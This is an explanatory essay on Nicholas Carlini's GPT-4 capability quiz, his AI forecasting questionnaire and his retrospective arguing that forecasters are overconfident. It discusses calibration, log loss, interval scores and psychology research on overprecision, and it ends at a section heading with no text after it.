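# Nicholas Carlini's AI forecasting retrospective and the evidence that forecasters are overconfident

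## Carlini's two forecasting exercises

In early 2025 Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who works on machine learning security, published a blog post called "AI forecasting retrospective: you're (probably) over-confident". A few months earlier he had invited visitors to his website to answer about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030, and to say how sure they were. None of the outcomes were known when he wrote the post, but he argues that many respondents were overconfident because their answers differed so much that no outcome could make as many of them right as their stated confidence implies.

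The data in Carlini's retrospective come from the November 2024 questionnaire. Readers often mistakenly think the post is about his 2023 quiz on what the language model GPT-4 could do, which has its own results.

Carlini's numbering of his posts supports this. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, an essay of 13 March 2025, Carlini (2025) places the essay in a series in which part 1 covers how he uses language models, part 2 is the questionnaire and "part 2.5" discusses other people's predictions. The series does not include the quiz. The retrospective must be older than the essay, which lists it. Because the retrospective mentions Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, Carlini must have written it in the seven or eight weeks between that announcement and the essay.

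Carlini mostly develops attacks that expose security and privacy risks in machine-learning systems. He and his co-authors once extracted hundreds of pieces of training data, including personal information, from GPT-2, an early language model. He spent seven years at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, then left in March 2025 for the AI company Anthropic, at first for a year, as he explained in *Career Update* (2025). He was still there in April 2026, when he gave Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026). Both exercises and the retrospective predate his move to Anthropic.

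### The 2023 quiz

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a quiz that Carlini describes as a game. The player reads a question with its correct answer, then types the probability that GPT-4 got it right, from 0 (certainly failed) to 1 (certainly succeeded). The first question is the capital of France, for which almost anyone would type a number close to 1. After each guess, the player sees how GPT-4 did and can use that to adjust the next guess.

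The other tasks range from integrating by parts to drawing the US flag, finding the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe, splitting a restaurant bill, solving crossword clues and playing a round of Wordle. Carlini lists all 28 tasks on the quiz's final page, where he also invites players to send in new questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses in GPT-4. If he chose his own questions by the same standard, the quiz contains more surprises than a random sample of everyday requests would, and a player who does badly on it may still have a fair idea of how GPT-4 handles ordinary work.

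Carlini built the quiz more or less out of irritation. He complains that many people speak very confidently about what language models can and can't do, and that some even talk about what such models could never do. His impression was that most of them didn't know what the models of the day could already do. The quiz lets them test themselves in private. On the final page, he says he hopes the player has learned what models like GPT-4 can do and how well the player's own confidence matched the results, and he calls the two lessons equally important.

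All the questions concern GPT-4 as it was at its launch in March 2023, so what the model did with each one is already settled. Carlini put the quiz online that August and later added a warning that this was "AGES ago in LLM time" and that current models probably behave very differently. A player therefore can't check a disputed question by trying it on a current model.

### The 2024 questionnaire

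Fifteen months later, in *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complained about how people view AI's future rather than its present. He wrote that many people he speaks with have very confident opinions about where AI is going, and that five years earlier they would have been just as confident and completely wrong. He offers no data for this claim, but it matters for reading the retrospective because it shows that he expected to find overconfidence before he received any answers.

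He also objected to vague predictions. He notes that people will say AIs "can never reason", but not that an AI system will never beat a human at Go, because that claim can be proven wrong and has been. Enthusiasts likewise will say that AIs are going to be as smart as people with PhDs, but not that an AI system will be able to pass Berkeley's PhD qualifying exam. People who make only vague predictions never have to admit a mistake, since there's always some sense of "reason" or "smart" in which the prediction still holds.

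His remedy was the questionnaire, which has roughly 30 questions. Half are yes/no questions, for which respondents give the probability that the event will happen. The other half concern quantities, for which respondents give a range they are 90% sure will contain the true value. Carlini asks about 2027 and 2030 so that respondents commit to both near-term and longer-term forecasts.

Carlini uses "AI system" throughout to mean a hypothetical system that can do anything as long as it receives no human input. A language model on its own counts, as does one that has access to the internet or a calculator, or one that writes programs and runs them. Someone who expects AI to fail at a task because language models are bad at arithmetic therefore can't claim to have been right if the model succeeds by using a calculator. An achievement doesn't count if a mathematician or programmer steers the model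 towards the result, even slightly, but with real systems it can be hard to decide what qualifies as steering.

Respondents could skip any question. Carlini kept the answers anonymous by default, gave everyone a permanent link to their own predictions, and let them compare these with other people's. Anyone who left an email address was to get only one message each January from 2026 to 2030, with a reminder of their predictions and a report on how accurate they were so far. He also asked respondents for permission to quote their explanations for their predictions in a planned follow-up post, which became the retrospective.

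### Calibration, hit rates and resolution

Carlini asks for predictions that are refutable and "calibrated", meaning that people should attach a degree of confidence to each belief, so that if they turn out wrong they can tell whether they were confidently wrong or just guessing. Forecasters use the word more exactly, and call a person calibrated if the things she considers 90% likely happen about nine times in ten, the things she considers 60% likely happen about six times in ten, and so on. Calibration is therefore a property of many forecasts taken together. One miss at 90% doesn't show that a forecaster is miscalibrated, because a calibrated forecaster should miss about one in ten of those predictions.

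Forecasters are overconfident when their stated confidence is higher than their hit rate, the share of their forecasts that turn out right. For example, someone who makes ten forecasts at 90% confidence and gets six right has a hit rate of 60%, so she is overconfident. If her hit rate were above 90%, she would be underconfident.

Bad luck could explain this result, but it would have to be quite bad. If each of the ten forecasts had a 90% chance of coming true, and they were independent, six or fewer would come true only about 1.3% of the time. Eight successes would need almost no explanation, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get eight or fewer about 26% of the time. Ten forecasts are enough to reveal a large error in confidence but far too few to reveal a modest one.

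Forecasts about AI are also unlikely to be independent. Someone who underestimates the general pace of progress will be wrong about several things for the same reason, so four such misses may amount to little more than one mistake.

Calibration differs from knowledge. A person who answers "50%" to a hundred yes/no questions, fifty of which come out yes, is perfectly calibrated but has given no information about which ones those are. Carlini separates the two when he reports a player's result on the quiz. He tells one player, whom he rates as highly overconfident, that she would have scored better with less confidence "without changing your total accuracy at all". She could have improved her score by being more honest about the limits of her knowledge, even if she knew no more about GPT-4.

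To forecast a quantity, people can give a 90% confidence interval instead of a single probability. This is a range that they are 90% sure will contain the outcome. For example, someone might say that a town will have between 40,000 and 46,000 inhabitants in 2030. Calibration can't be judged from one range, but out of a hundred, about ninety should contain the true figure. If only sixty do, the ranges were too narrow, which means the forecaster was overconfident, and if all hundred do, they were too wide.

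Respondents can raise their hit rates, though, just by giving wider ranges. Someone who says that the town will have between zero and a billion inhabitants is certain to be right, but the forecast is useless. A high hit rate is therefore useful only if the ranges are also reasonably narrow. Carlini also lets respondents choose how to split the remaining 10% between outcomes below the range and outcomes above it. Someone who fears a stall in AI progress and someone who fears an explosion could both follow his instruction faithfully and give quite different ranges.

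Calculating a hit rate requires first deciding how each question came out. Forecasters call this step resolution, and it should follow a rule that everyone knew beforehand. Carlini's own example shows why even a refutable claim needs such a rule. "An AI system will be able to pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley" is a great improvement on "AIs will be as smart as PhDs", but it leaves open which department's exam counts, who the examiners are, and whether a pass on the third attempt is enough. Without a rule fixed in advance, a forecaster who stands to lose can choose the reading on which she wins.

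### Knowing a model and foreseeing the future

The quiz is an unusual kind of forecasting because GPT-4 produced its answers before anyone played. Only the player is uncertain about the outcome, so Carlini can score each guess immediately. The quiz measures knowledge of an existing system, and someone who had used GPT-4 every day in the spring of 2023 would start with a real advantage.

It's much less clear that the same experience would help with a question about 2030, which depends on how much companies spend, whether they run short of data or chips, and research that nobody has done yet. Knowing whether GPT-4 can draw a flag is a different skill from judging how technologies develop, and a person could have either one without the other. A result from the quiz therefore doesn't transfer directly to the questionnaire. If players turn out to be overconfident about a model they could have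 tried for themselves, that is some reason to suspect that people are also overconfident about AI five years ahead, where they have less to go on. It doesn't establish that they are, because people may well be more careful when a question is obviously hard, and several of the quiz questions look easy.

The exercises also differ in how soon they give feedback. A quiz player who starts out overconfident finds out within a few questions and can become less confident before the end. Questionnaire respondents waited more than a year for their first reminder, which still came before the earliest date in the questions.

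The participants in both exercises were volunteers who visited Carlini's website, so they are a poor basis for conclusions about people in general, or even about AI researchers. Respondents to the questionnaire could also skip questions, so different groups may have answered different questions. Carlini warned participants in both exercises against overconfidence, so any he found occurred despite the warning. The quiz displays "But don't be over-confident!" next to the box where players type a probability, and the questionnaire's introduction urges respondents to make calibrated predictions.

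For the retrospective, the largest difference between the two exercises is when they could be scored. By early 2025, Carlini had been able for a year and a half to score each quiz player against GPT-4's actual answers. The questionnaire had given him probabilities and ranges, but none of the outcomes were known yet, so he could not compute anyone's hit rate and could only compare respondents with one another.

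## The GPT-4 quiz: predictions scored against known answers

Carlini grades each guess in the quiz with log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the player gave to what actually happened. That probability is the number the player typed if GPT-4 got the question right, and one minus that number if GPT-4 got it wrong. A lower score is better.

| Probability given to what happened | Log loss |
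|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.30 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 |

Greater confidence raises the penalty for a wrong answer by more than it lowers the penalty for a right one. Moving from 50% to 90% lowers a player's penalty by 0.59 if she is right and raises it by 1.61 if she is wrong. Moving from 90% to 99.9% lowers it by only another 0.10 if she is right but raises it by another 4.61 if she is wrong. In theory, the penalty for complete certainty in a wrong answer is infinite, but the largest on the quiz's public score sheets is 6.908, which is the penalty for giving the correct answer a probability of 0.1%. The site therefore appears to treat a 0 as 0.001 and a 1 as 0.999.

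Under this rule, players get the lowest expected loss by typing the probability they believe. Suppose a player is 70% sure that GPT-4 succeeded. If she types 0.7, her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20, or 0.61. If she exaggerates and types 0.99, her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 4.61, or 1.39.

A player who knows nothing about GPT-4 and answers 0.5 every time gets a log loss of 0.69. A player who knows more, and whose confidence matches her hit rate, scores lower in the long run. An average far above 0.69 over many questions therefore requires unjustified confidence, not just ignorance.

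### What the players scored

Each player's score sheet lists their loss on each of the 28 questions next to the other players' average loss. Those averages have a mean of 1.40. Carlini points out on the sheet that players could have guaranteed themselves a loss of 0.69, about half as much, by leaving every answer at the default of 50-50. Two sheets with slightly different averages for individual questions have the same mean.

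Players beat 0.69 on only two questions, the capital of France (0.12) and integration by parts (0.56). They did worst on the questions labeled "ASCII hello" (2.39), "Tic-tac-toe best move" (2.22), "Drawing hello" (2.14) and "JavaScript removal" (2.07) in the sheet. A player who gives a 9% chance to what happened gets a loss of 2.39. The players' confidence still matters, though GPT-4's failures on the quiz don't show what current models can do.

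A small number of extreme answers could account for much of the average loss of 1.40. On the question about the capital of France, the average loss was 0.118, which is what you would get if 98.3% of players typed 1 and the other 1.7% typed 0, as a joke or because they misread the scale. Across the whole quiz, the mean would be 1.38 if eight answers in nine were 50% and the ninth was certain and wrong. The averages therefore show that the players' answers, taken together, were overconfident on these questions, but not that the typical player was overconfident.

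Nor did players have much reason to be careful, since a reckless guess cost them nothing but points.

### Two score sheets

A few answers can dominate a player's score. On one anonymous sheet, whose address ends in 734ecae, the average loss was 1.23, a little better than other people's. The player answered 13 of the 28 questions with near certainty and got 10 of them right. The other three ("Happy Birthday", "Base-64 encoded python" and "US state population") each received the maximum penalty of 6.908. Together they account for 20.7 of the total loss of 34.5, or 60%. The average loss on the remaining 25 questions was 0.55.

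Bad luck is not a plausible explanation. If each answer had a 99.9% chance of being right, and the questions were independent, the chance of three or more misses in 13 would be about three in ten million. She got 77% of those answers right. If she had entered 77% for each, without changing any of her opinions, her average loss would have fallen from 1.23 to 0.74.

She was almost certain, and right, about "Drawing hello" and "Words from letters", though, where other players' average penalties were 2.14 and 1.98.

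A second public sheet has a much lower average loss, 0.85. This player was never nearly certain of a wrong answer. Her worst loss was 2.31, for being 90% sure and wrong about the best move in tic-tac-toe. Yet Carlini calls her "wildly over-confident" and the first player only "highly" so.

Converting the losses back into probabilities allows a direct comparison of the two players' confidence. The first player was on the right side of 50% on 15 of the 28 questions, and her average confidence in the side she favoured was 83%. The second was right on 14, with an average confidence of 74%. Both counts treat a few answers that fell just on the wrong side of 50% as misses. Subtracting the hit rate from the average confidence gives a gap of 29 percentage points for the first player and 24 for the second, which ranks them in the opposite order from Carlini's verdicts.

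His wording suggests that he is instead judging how much less confident each player should have been. He tells the second player that she would have scored better if she had been "massively less confident". She was barely more confident when she was right (75% on average) than when she was wrong (72%), so in hindsight she should have stayed close to 50% throughout. The first player averaged 90% when she was right and 75% when she was wrong, so some of her confidence was worth keeping.

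That would explain how the player with the better score could get the harsher verdict. Log loss depends heavily on how extreme a player's worst mistakes are. The second player made no extreme mistakes, but she was still badly calibrated.

### Did surprising questions make players look overconfident?

Carlini's invitation to players suggests that he favoured surprising questions. If he did, a sensible player would do badly on the quiz. Psychologists have argued for decades about this problem of how questions are selected.

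Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people judge the reliability of their knowledge well, provided the questions are a representative sample of the subject. Their example is guessing which of two German cities is larger. Someone who doesn't know the populations might rely on a cue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top division. Among West German cities of more than 100,000 people, when only one of the two had such a team, it was the larger city 91% of the time. Someone who relies on this cue and says they are 91% sure is perfectly calibrated over all such pairs. But if a quizmaster picks pairs because their answers are surprising, most will come from the other 9%, and the same person will look overconfident.

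The psychologist Peter Juslin also argued in 1994 that unrepresentative questions could make people appear overconfident. The quiz's difficulty could have had the same effect. According to *The trouble with overconfidence*, people overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. The quiz was very hard for the two players above, who were on the right side of 50% about half the time, no better than chance.

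Other psychologists have replied that selection doesn't fully explain overconfidence, as Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found in 1992. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments by Lee Ross and his colleagues, who collected more than 10,000 predictions that people made about their own and others' behaviour. These were everyday judgments rather than obscure trivia, and people were still overconfident by roughly 10 to 15%, though that is much smaller than the gaps on the two score sheets.

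Some of the effect may also be noise. If people's sense of their own uncertainty is well calibrated but they report it with random error, their most extreme answers will tend to be too extreme, and they will look overconfident even if they have no bias towards confidence.

The quiz offers a rough test of the selection argument. A player who kept getting surprised could have worked out from the feedback that the questions were tricky and moved their predictions towards 50%. The score sheets seem to list the questions in the order of play, starting with the capital of France. Players' average loss was 1.45 on the first half, excluding the two easy opening questions, and 1.51 on the second half. Later questions may have been harder, but there is no sign that players learned to be more careful. Selection is a weaker excuse for being caught out by the twentieth question than by the first few.

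Players may have found it hard to apply what they learned from one question to the next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then showed them how it had answered another and let them revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Carlini's questions cover topics as different as restaurant bills, chess and theory of mind, so players may have thought each surprising result applied only to that task.

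People adjust their estimates of an AI's performance when tasks repeat and they receive feedback. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions in four recurring categories and estimated how well an AI system or another person had done on each set. Without feedback, people expected the AI to outscore them by 3.0 points out of 12 and another person to outscore them by 0.8. Those who received feedback changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that.

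### How people predict models in controlled studies

The best check on the selection argument is a study that didn't choose its questions to surprise people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) took 414 maths problems from an international school test and paid 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT 3.5 had solved them. On average, people put its chance of success at 80%, and the actual success rate was 82%.

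So the average overconfidence disappeared, but people still made large errors. They assumed that problems that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, and gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. It actually solved about 80% at every level of difficulty, so they were too optimistic about the easy problems and too pessimistic about the hard ones.

Moreover, 43% of all their predictions were exactly 100%. Dreyfuss and Raux didn't use log loss, but it is easy to estimate how those predictions would have scored in Carlini's quiz. If ChatGPT failed a fifth of those problems too, the misses alone would have added 0.43 × 0.2 × 6.9, or about 0.6, to the average loss. That is close to the 0.69 a player would get by answering 50% to every question, even though these people's average belief was off by only two percentage points. People can therefore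 have a high log loss and still have a good general idea of how capable a model is.

Results differ when people can read a model's answer before judging it, which players of Carlini's quiz could not. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Participants judged 40 questions each, and on multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, they were more confident in the correct answer only about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75 to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting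 errors.

But the selection problem applies here too. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose questions across levels of model confidence, so their sample had more shaky answers than a random one would. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the multiple-choice questions in the sample, and Google's PaLM 2 on 50%. Someone whose trust in these models was appropriate for ordinary questions would have looked overconfident on these. The problem has less effect on the finding that people can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, because that finding doesn't depend on how confident they were overall.

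Vafa and colleagues also asked whether more capable models are easier to predict. They collected 18,972 examples of people revising, or not revising, their expectations on questions from 79 tasks, and trained a small language model to imitate the revisions. They compared these simulated expectations with the real performance of eight models. When wrongly trusting a model was no worse than wrongly distrusting it, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 came last with 0.379. The top score in that setting was only 0.392, so the differences between models were small, and the ranking relies on simulated rather than actual beliefs. Still, the result suggests that people can trust a strong model more than its performance justifies.

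Language models are also overconfident about their own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from three families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 coding tasks before trying it, and every model overestimated its success rate.

People sometimes err towards distrust when their own money is involved. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. After a 10% error rate, someone who expected that rate to continue and didn't mind risk should have bid up to 45 cents, but the average bid was 27 cents. After a 50% error rate, the break-even bid was 25 cents and the average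 bid was 21 cents.

Low bids don't necessarily mean that participants had a low opinion of the tool, since they had to write the instructions themselves and may have disliked gambling. The study also provides some evidence against the idea that people always judge AI by human standards of difficulty. Bids fell to 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and to 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

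## The 2025 retrospective: what the spread of forecasts can prove

Carlini's main example in the retrospective is a question about competitive programming, in which contestants race to write programs that solve set problems. Each respondent gave a range for how well AI systems would do and was supposed to be 90% sure that the result would fall inside it. But the ranges overlap so little that at least half of them will miss the result, whatever it is.

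In a made-up example, ten people forecast the percentage of human contestants that the best AI system will beat. Five say 85–99, three say 50–80 and two say 20–45.

| Outcome | Forecasters who are right |
|---|---|
| 90 | 5 |
| 82 | 0 |
| 65 | 3 |
| 30 | 2 |

No single outcome could fall inside more than half of the ten forecasters' ranges. If their 90% confidence were justified, about nine of the ranges should contain the outcome. The group will therefore fall at least 40 percentage points short of 90%, and further short if the outcome is below 85.

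The largest overlap is only an upper limit on the hit rate, which can be far lower. In an experiment reported in *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken asked 20 software professionals for 90% ranges for the hours needed to complete a project that another team had already finished. The most popular values, between 1,010 and 1,080 hours, lie inside 11 of the 20 ranges, so the largest overlap was 55%, close to Carlini's figure. The project had taken about 2,400 hours, which only two of the ranges included. From the ranges alone, one could have worked out that the group's hit rate would be at least 35 percentage points below 90%, but it was 80 points below.

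For the same reason, agreement isn't evidence of good calibration. Carlini's method can only detect overconfidence that leads people to disagree. If all ten people in the made-up case had given the range 85–99, the largest overlap would have been 100%, but they would all still have been wrong if the outcome had been 70.

We also can't tell from the spread of forecasts who is overconfident. The five people who said 85–99 may be perfectly calibrated and the other five overconfident. Carlini's "you're (probably) over-confident" is a reasonable guess about a randomly chosen respondent, but someone with a good record on similar questions would have reason to think it doesn't apply to her.

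A few careless answers couldn't produce this result, though they could have accounted for much of the average loss on the quiz. If 90% of the careful respondents' ranges shared some value and none of the careless respondents' ranges included it, about 44% of all respondents would have to be careless to bring the share of ranges containing that value down to 50%.

A more serious possibility is that respondents understood the question differently. An AI system that can submit thousands of attempts at each problem will do better than one that gets a single attempt. Two people who imagined different contests could therefore give ranges that don't overlap, and both could be right about the contest they had in mind.

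### How often a calibrated group can disagree this much

A calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges miss one time in ten, and many forecasters could miss on the same question. Forecasters can therefore be well calibrated even if their ranges overlap little on one question, but not if this happens over a long series of questions.

Let *f* be the share of questions on which the largest overlap is 50% or less. On those questions, at most half of the ranges can be right. On the others, all of them might be. If about the same number of people answer each question, the group's overall hit rate is at most

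0.5*f* + (1 − *f*) = 1 − 0.5*f*.

A calibrated group needs a hit rate of 90% in the long run, so *f* can be at most 0.2, or one question in five. The questionnaire has about 15 questions that ask for ranges, so about three of them could have an overlap this small. More generally, a calibrated group's largest overlap must average at least 90% across questions, because the hit rate can't exceed that average.

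One in five is a generous allowance. If forecasters' errors were independent, the chance of ten or more out of 20 calibrated forecasters missing the same question would be less than 1 in 100,000, so even one such question would be very hard to explain. But forecasters read the same news and fall into a few camps, so a whole camp can be wrong together.

Carlini's case therefore depends on his statement that the pattern is consistent across the questions. He supports it mostly with charts and gives few numbers. A list of the largest overlap on each question would be much better evidence, and he could calculate it from the answers he already has.

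### Valuations, prices and theorems

The charts cover topics including the value of AI labs, theorem proving, unemployment and the cost of a million words of AI output. On valuations, some respondents gave ranges as narrow as $300–500 billion. The top of that range is only two thirds higher than the bottom, which leaves little room for error in an industry where a company's value can double between funding rounds. Someone who knows a lot might be justified in giving such a narrow range, but other respondents were just as sure of ranges that don't overlap with it, which is evidence of overconfidence.

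Charts can mislead when the answers differ by factors of ten or a hundred, as price forecasts easily can. On an axis that runs to $10, ranges of 1–2 cents and 10–20 cents would look almost identical, although no price could fall inside both. The largest overlap is the same whether the axis is in dollars, cents or logarithms, because each range still contains the same outcomes.

Some of the scales also have a maximum, which can hide disagreement. If a scale stopped at $1 trillion, someone who expected $2 trillion and someone who expected $5 trillion would both have to answer near the top, and their ranges would appear to agree. This makes the largest overlap too high, so it can't explain why the overlap is low. A maximum also makes it harder to judge whether a range that ends there is too narrow.

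The questions about theorems and unemployment are hard to resolve. Textbook exercises and research results are both theorems, so a forecast about what AI can prove depends heavily on which ones count. Unemployment rises in recessions whatever AI does, and forecasters who agree about AI may disagree about the economy. Some of the spread on these questions probably comes from different readings of "theorem" and different expectations for the economy.

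Respondents could skip questions, so the people most aware that they knew little about a topic, such as company valuations, may have skipped the question on it. The remaining ranges would then be narrower than those of the readership as a whole. The readership is also self-selected, and having more respondents would not fix either problem.

Carlini also compares forecasts for 2027 and 2030 on whether frontier models will still use transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models. A person can be more confident about 2027 without contradiction, since a rival design would have less time to take over. Someone who gives transformers a 90% chance of lasting two years, and thinks the risk of replacement is the same every year, should give them about a 77% chance of lasting five. A much larger drop would imply that she expects the risk to rise. This comparison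 can show whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other, but consistent forecasts can still be overconfident.

### Yes/no questions

The argument also applies to probabilities. The answers to a question about board games form two peaks, with one group of respondents giving the event a much higher probability than the other.

Suppose half the respondents say 90% and the other half say 10%. Everyone is then 90% confident in one of the two outcomes, and exactly half will be right. Their average log loss will be 1.20 whichever outcome occurs, compared with 0.69 if they had all said 50%. A calibrated group could split this way on at most one question in five, for the same reason as with ranges.

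The distance between the peaks matters, because two peaks close to the middle are ordinary disagreement. If half the forecasters say 70% and half say 30%, their average loss is 0.78, only slightly worse than if they had all said 50%, and a calibrated group could split this way on up to three questions in five.

### Forecasts that seem to contradict each other

Carlini points out that some of the forecasts are hard to reconcile. For example, respondents predict that AI will do great damage, but also predict that it will give non-experts little help.

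These predictions might come from different people. If 45% of respondents expect large damage and 45% expect little help to non-experts, there may be nobody who expects both. If each figure is 60%, at least 20% of respondents must expect both. Charts that treat each question separately don't show the actual overlap, but Carlini could find it by comparing each person's answers, which he stores together.

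Even a person who makes both predictions isn't necessarily contradicting herself. Skilled criminals could do a lot of damage with AI, and so could a company's own AI system if it failed. These pairs of answers are a good reason to ask respondents to explain their reasoning, but they add little evidence that forecasters are overconfident.

### Why hit rates are not enough

Once the outcomes are known, hit rates alone won't score the ranges fairly, because someone who answers 0–100 to every question about a percentage can't miss. Rewarding people for getting as close as possible to a 90% hit rate doesn't help either. In a reply to readers of *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a co-author points out that someone with ten questions could reach 90% by giving nine ranges too wide to miss and one absurd range that is sure to be wrong.

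The interval score avoids both problems. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to use it for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. For a 90% range, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. If the outcome is 99, three possible forecasts score as follows:

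| Range | Width | Distance missed by | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0–100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20–60 | 40 | 39 | 820 |

The first two forecasts have the same hit rate, but the useful one gets a much better interval score. The score also penalises the confident miss far more than the empty answer.

Because of the factor of 20, forecasters do best on average by giving their honest 90% range. Suppose a forecaster raises the top of her range by one point. This always adds 1 to her score, but it subtracts 20 if the outcome is above the new top. She should therefore keep raising the top until she thinks the chance of a higher outcome is only 1 in 20, or 5%. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, which leaves 90% in between. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters do best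 on average by reporting what they really believe. Log loss, which Carlini used for the quiz, is also proper.

The interval score doesn't fit the questionnaire perfectly. It assumes respondents leave a 5% chance on each side of their range, but Carlini let them divide the remaining 10% as they liked. Someone who honestly left 9% above her range and 1% below would score worse than if she had shifted it upward. The score also depends on units, so a miss of $10 billion can't simply be averaged with a miss of ten percentage points.

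### Experiments on 90% ranges

Psychologists have known since 1969 that people's ranges tend to be too narrow. In experiments, people's 90% ranges usually contain the right answer less than half the time. Moore and Healy call this overprecision, meaning too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate.

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people for 95% ranges on 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. The ranges contained the truth only 43% of the time, and nobody was well calibrated. The typical person would have needed ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%. If errors followed a bell curve, ranges about three and a half times wider would have been enough, so some misses must have been enormous. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found ranges that were sometimes only 40% as wide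 as they should have been. They found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers.

Surprising questions could inflate these figures, as they could on the quiz, but the choice of questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People are often underconfident on easy tests when they give probabilities, yet in experiments that ask for ranges, the ranges are almost never too wide.

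Expertise doesn't seem to help much either. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv compared IT professionals with students on questions about the IT industry and the students' university. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the true answer about as often as the non-experts' ranges. If the same is true of AI, the machine-learning researchers among Carlini's readers may have made better forecasts than the others without being any better calibrated.

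Warning people about overconfidence has had mixed results. Yaniv and Foster report that people in earlier experiments kept giving narrow ranges after being warned, which makes it less surprising that Carlini's request for calibrated answers wasn't enough. But *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty countries and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Before the training, the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, even though their jobs gave them strong reasons to judge uncertainty well.

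Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, studied where the extra certainty comes from. They found that people had a roughly accurate idea of how much outcomes vary. According to an earlier version of the paper, people went wrong by making no further allowance for their own ignorance. A forecaster making this mistake about an AI lab's valuation might allow for the usual ups and downs of technology shares, but not for the chance that she has misunderstood the business.

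Some older evidence is also specifically about AI forecasts. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 questions on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Only two of the outcomes fell inside the middle 50% of the forecast, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 0.2% of the time. The questions probably weren't independent, so the result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

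### Did respondents mean 90%?

People may give narrow ranges because they are trying to be helpful. Yaniv and Foster proposed in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* that people who estimate a quantity trade accuracy against informativeness. In one experiment, they told participants that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, 140–150 or 50–300. About 90% chose 140–150, although only the wider range contained the true number.

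Jørgensen and colleagues found the same preference. They showed 37 software professionals the records of two developers who had both given 90% ranges. One gave narrow ranges and was right on three tasks out of five, while the other gave wide ranges and was right on four. All but two preferred the developer with the narrow ranges. A developer who gives honest ranges may well look incompetent to professionals like these.

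If people asked for a 90% range are mainly trying to be informative, they may pay little attention to the 90%. Jørgensen and colleagues asked four groups of students for ranges at 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% confidence. The typical width was 0.8 times the estimate in the 50% group and 0.7 times in each of the others. If 0.8 was the correct width for 50% confidence and errors followed a bell curve, the 90% ranges should have been about 2.0 times the estimate and the 99% ranges about 3.1 times.

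People don't even seem to believe their own 90% ranges. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found that people's confidence in such ranges could be 50% or less. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* cites another experiment in which people gave ten 90% ranges and then guessed, on average, that six were right. It also describes a study in which 39% of 80% ranges contained the truth when people gave the ranges directly, compared with 57% when they gave the lower and upper limits in answer to separate questions. Carlini asked for ranges directly, the format that produces more misses.

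This explanation would greatly weaken the retrospective's argument. If respondents were only 60% sure of their ranges, a largest overlap of 50% would put them at least 10 points short instead of 40. A group that was calibrated at 60% could have an overlap that small on four questions in five, so even a fairly consistent pattern would prove little about what they believed. Their stated confidence would still be too high, and anyone who relied on the ranges would be misled. But their mistake would be in how they used the number 90, and their view of how uncertain the future of AI is might be sensible.

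The yes/no questions are a better test because respondents can't make an answer more informative by narrowing a range. Someone who gives an event a 95% chance has no obvious reason to do so unless she believes it. If the two peaks on the board-game question are far apart, and many other yes/no questions have the same pattern, a wish to be informative won't explain that pattern.

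## What had happened by December 2026

Carlini doesn't appear to have published any resolutions for the questionnaire. None of its questions had come due by December 2026, because the earliest ask about 2027, but some answers are already fairly clear. A question about whether AI will do something by a certain date can resolve yes as soon as AI does it, but can resolve no only after the date has passed. Early results therefore mostly count against people who expected too little of AI.

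### Famous conjectures

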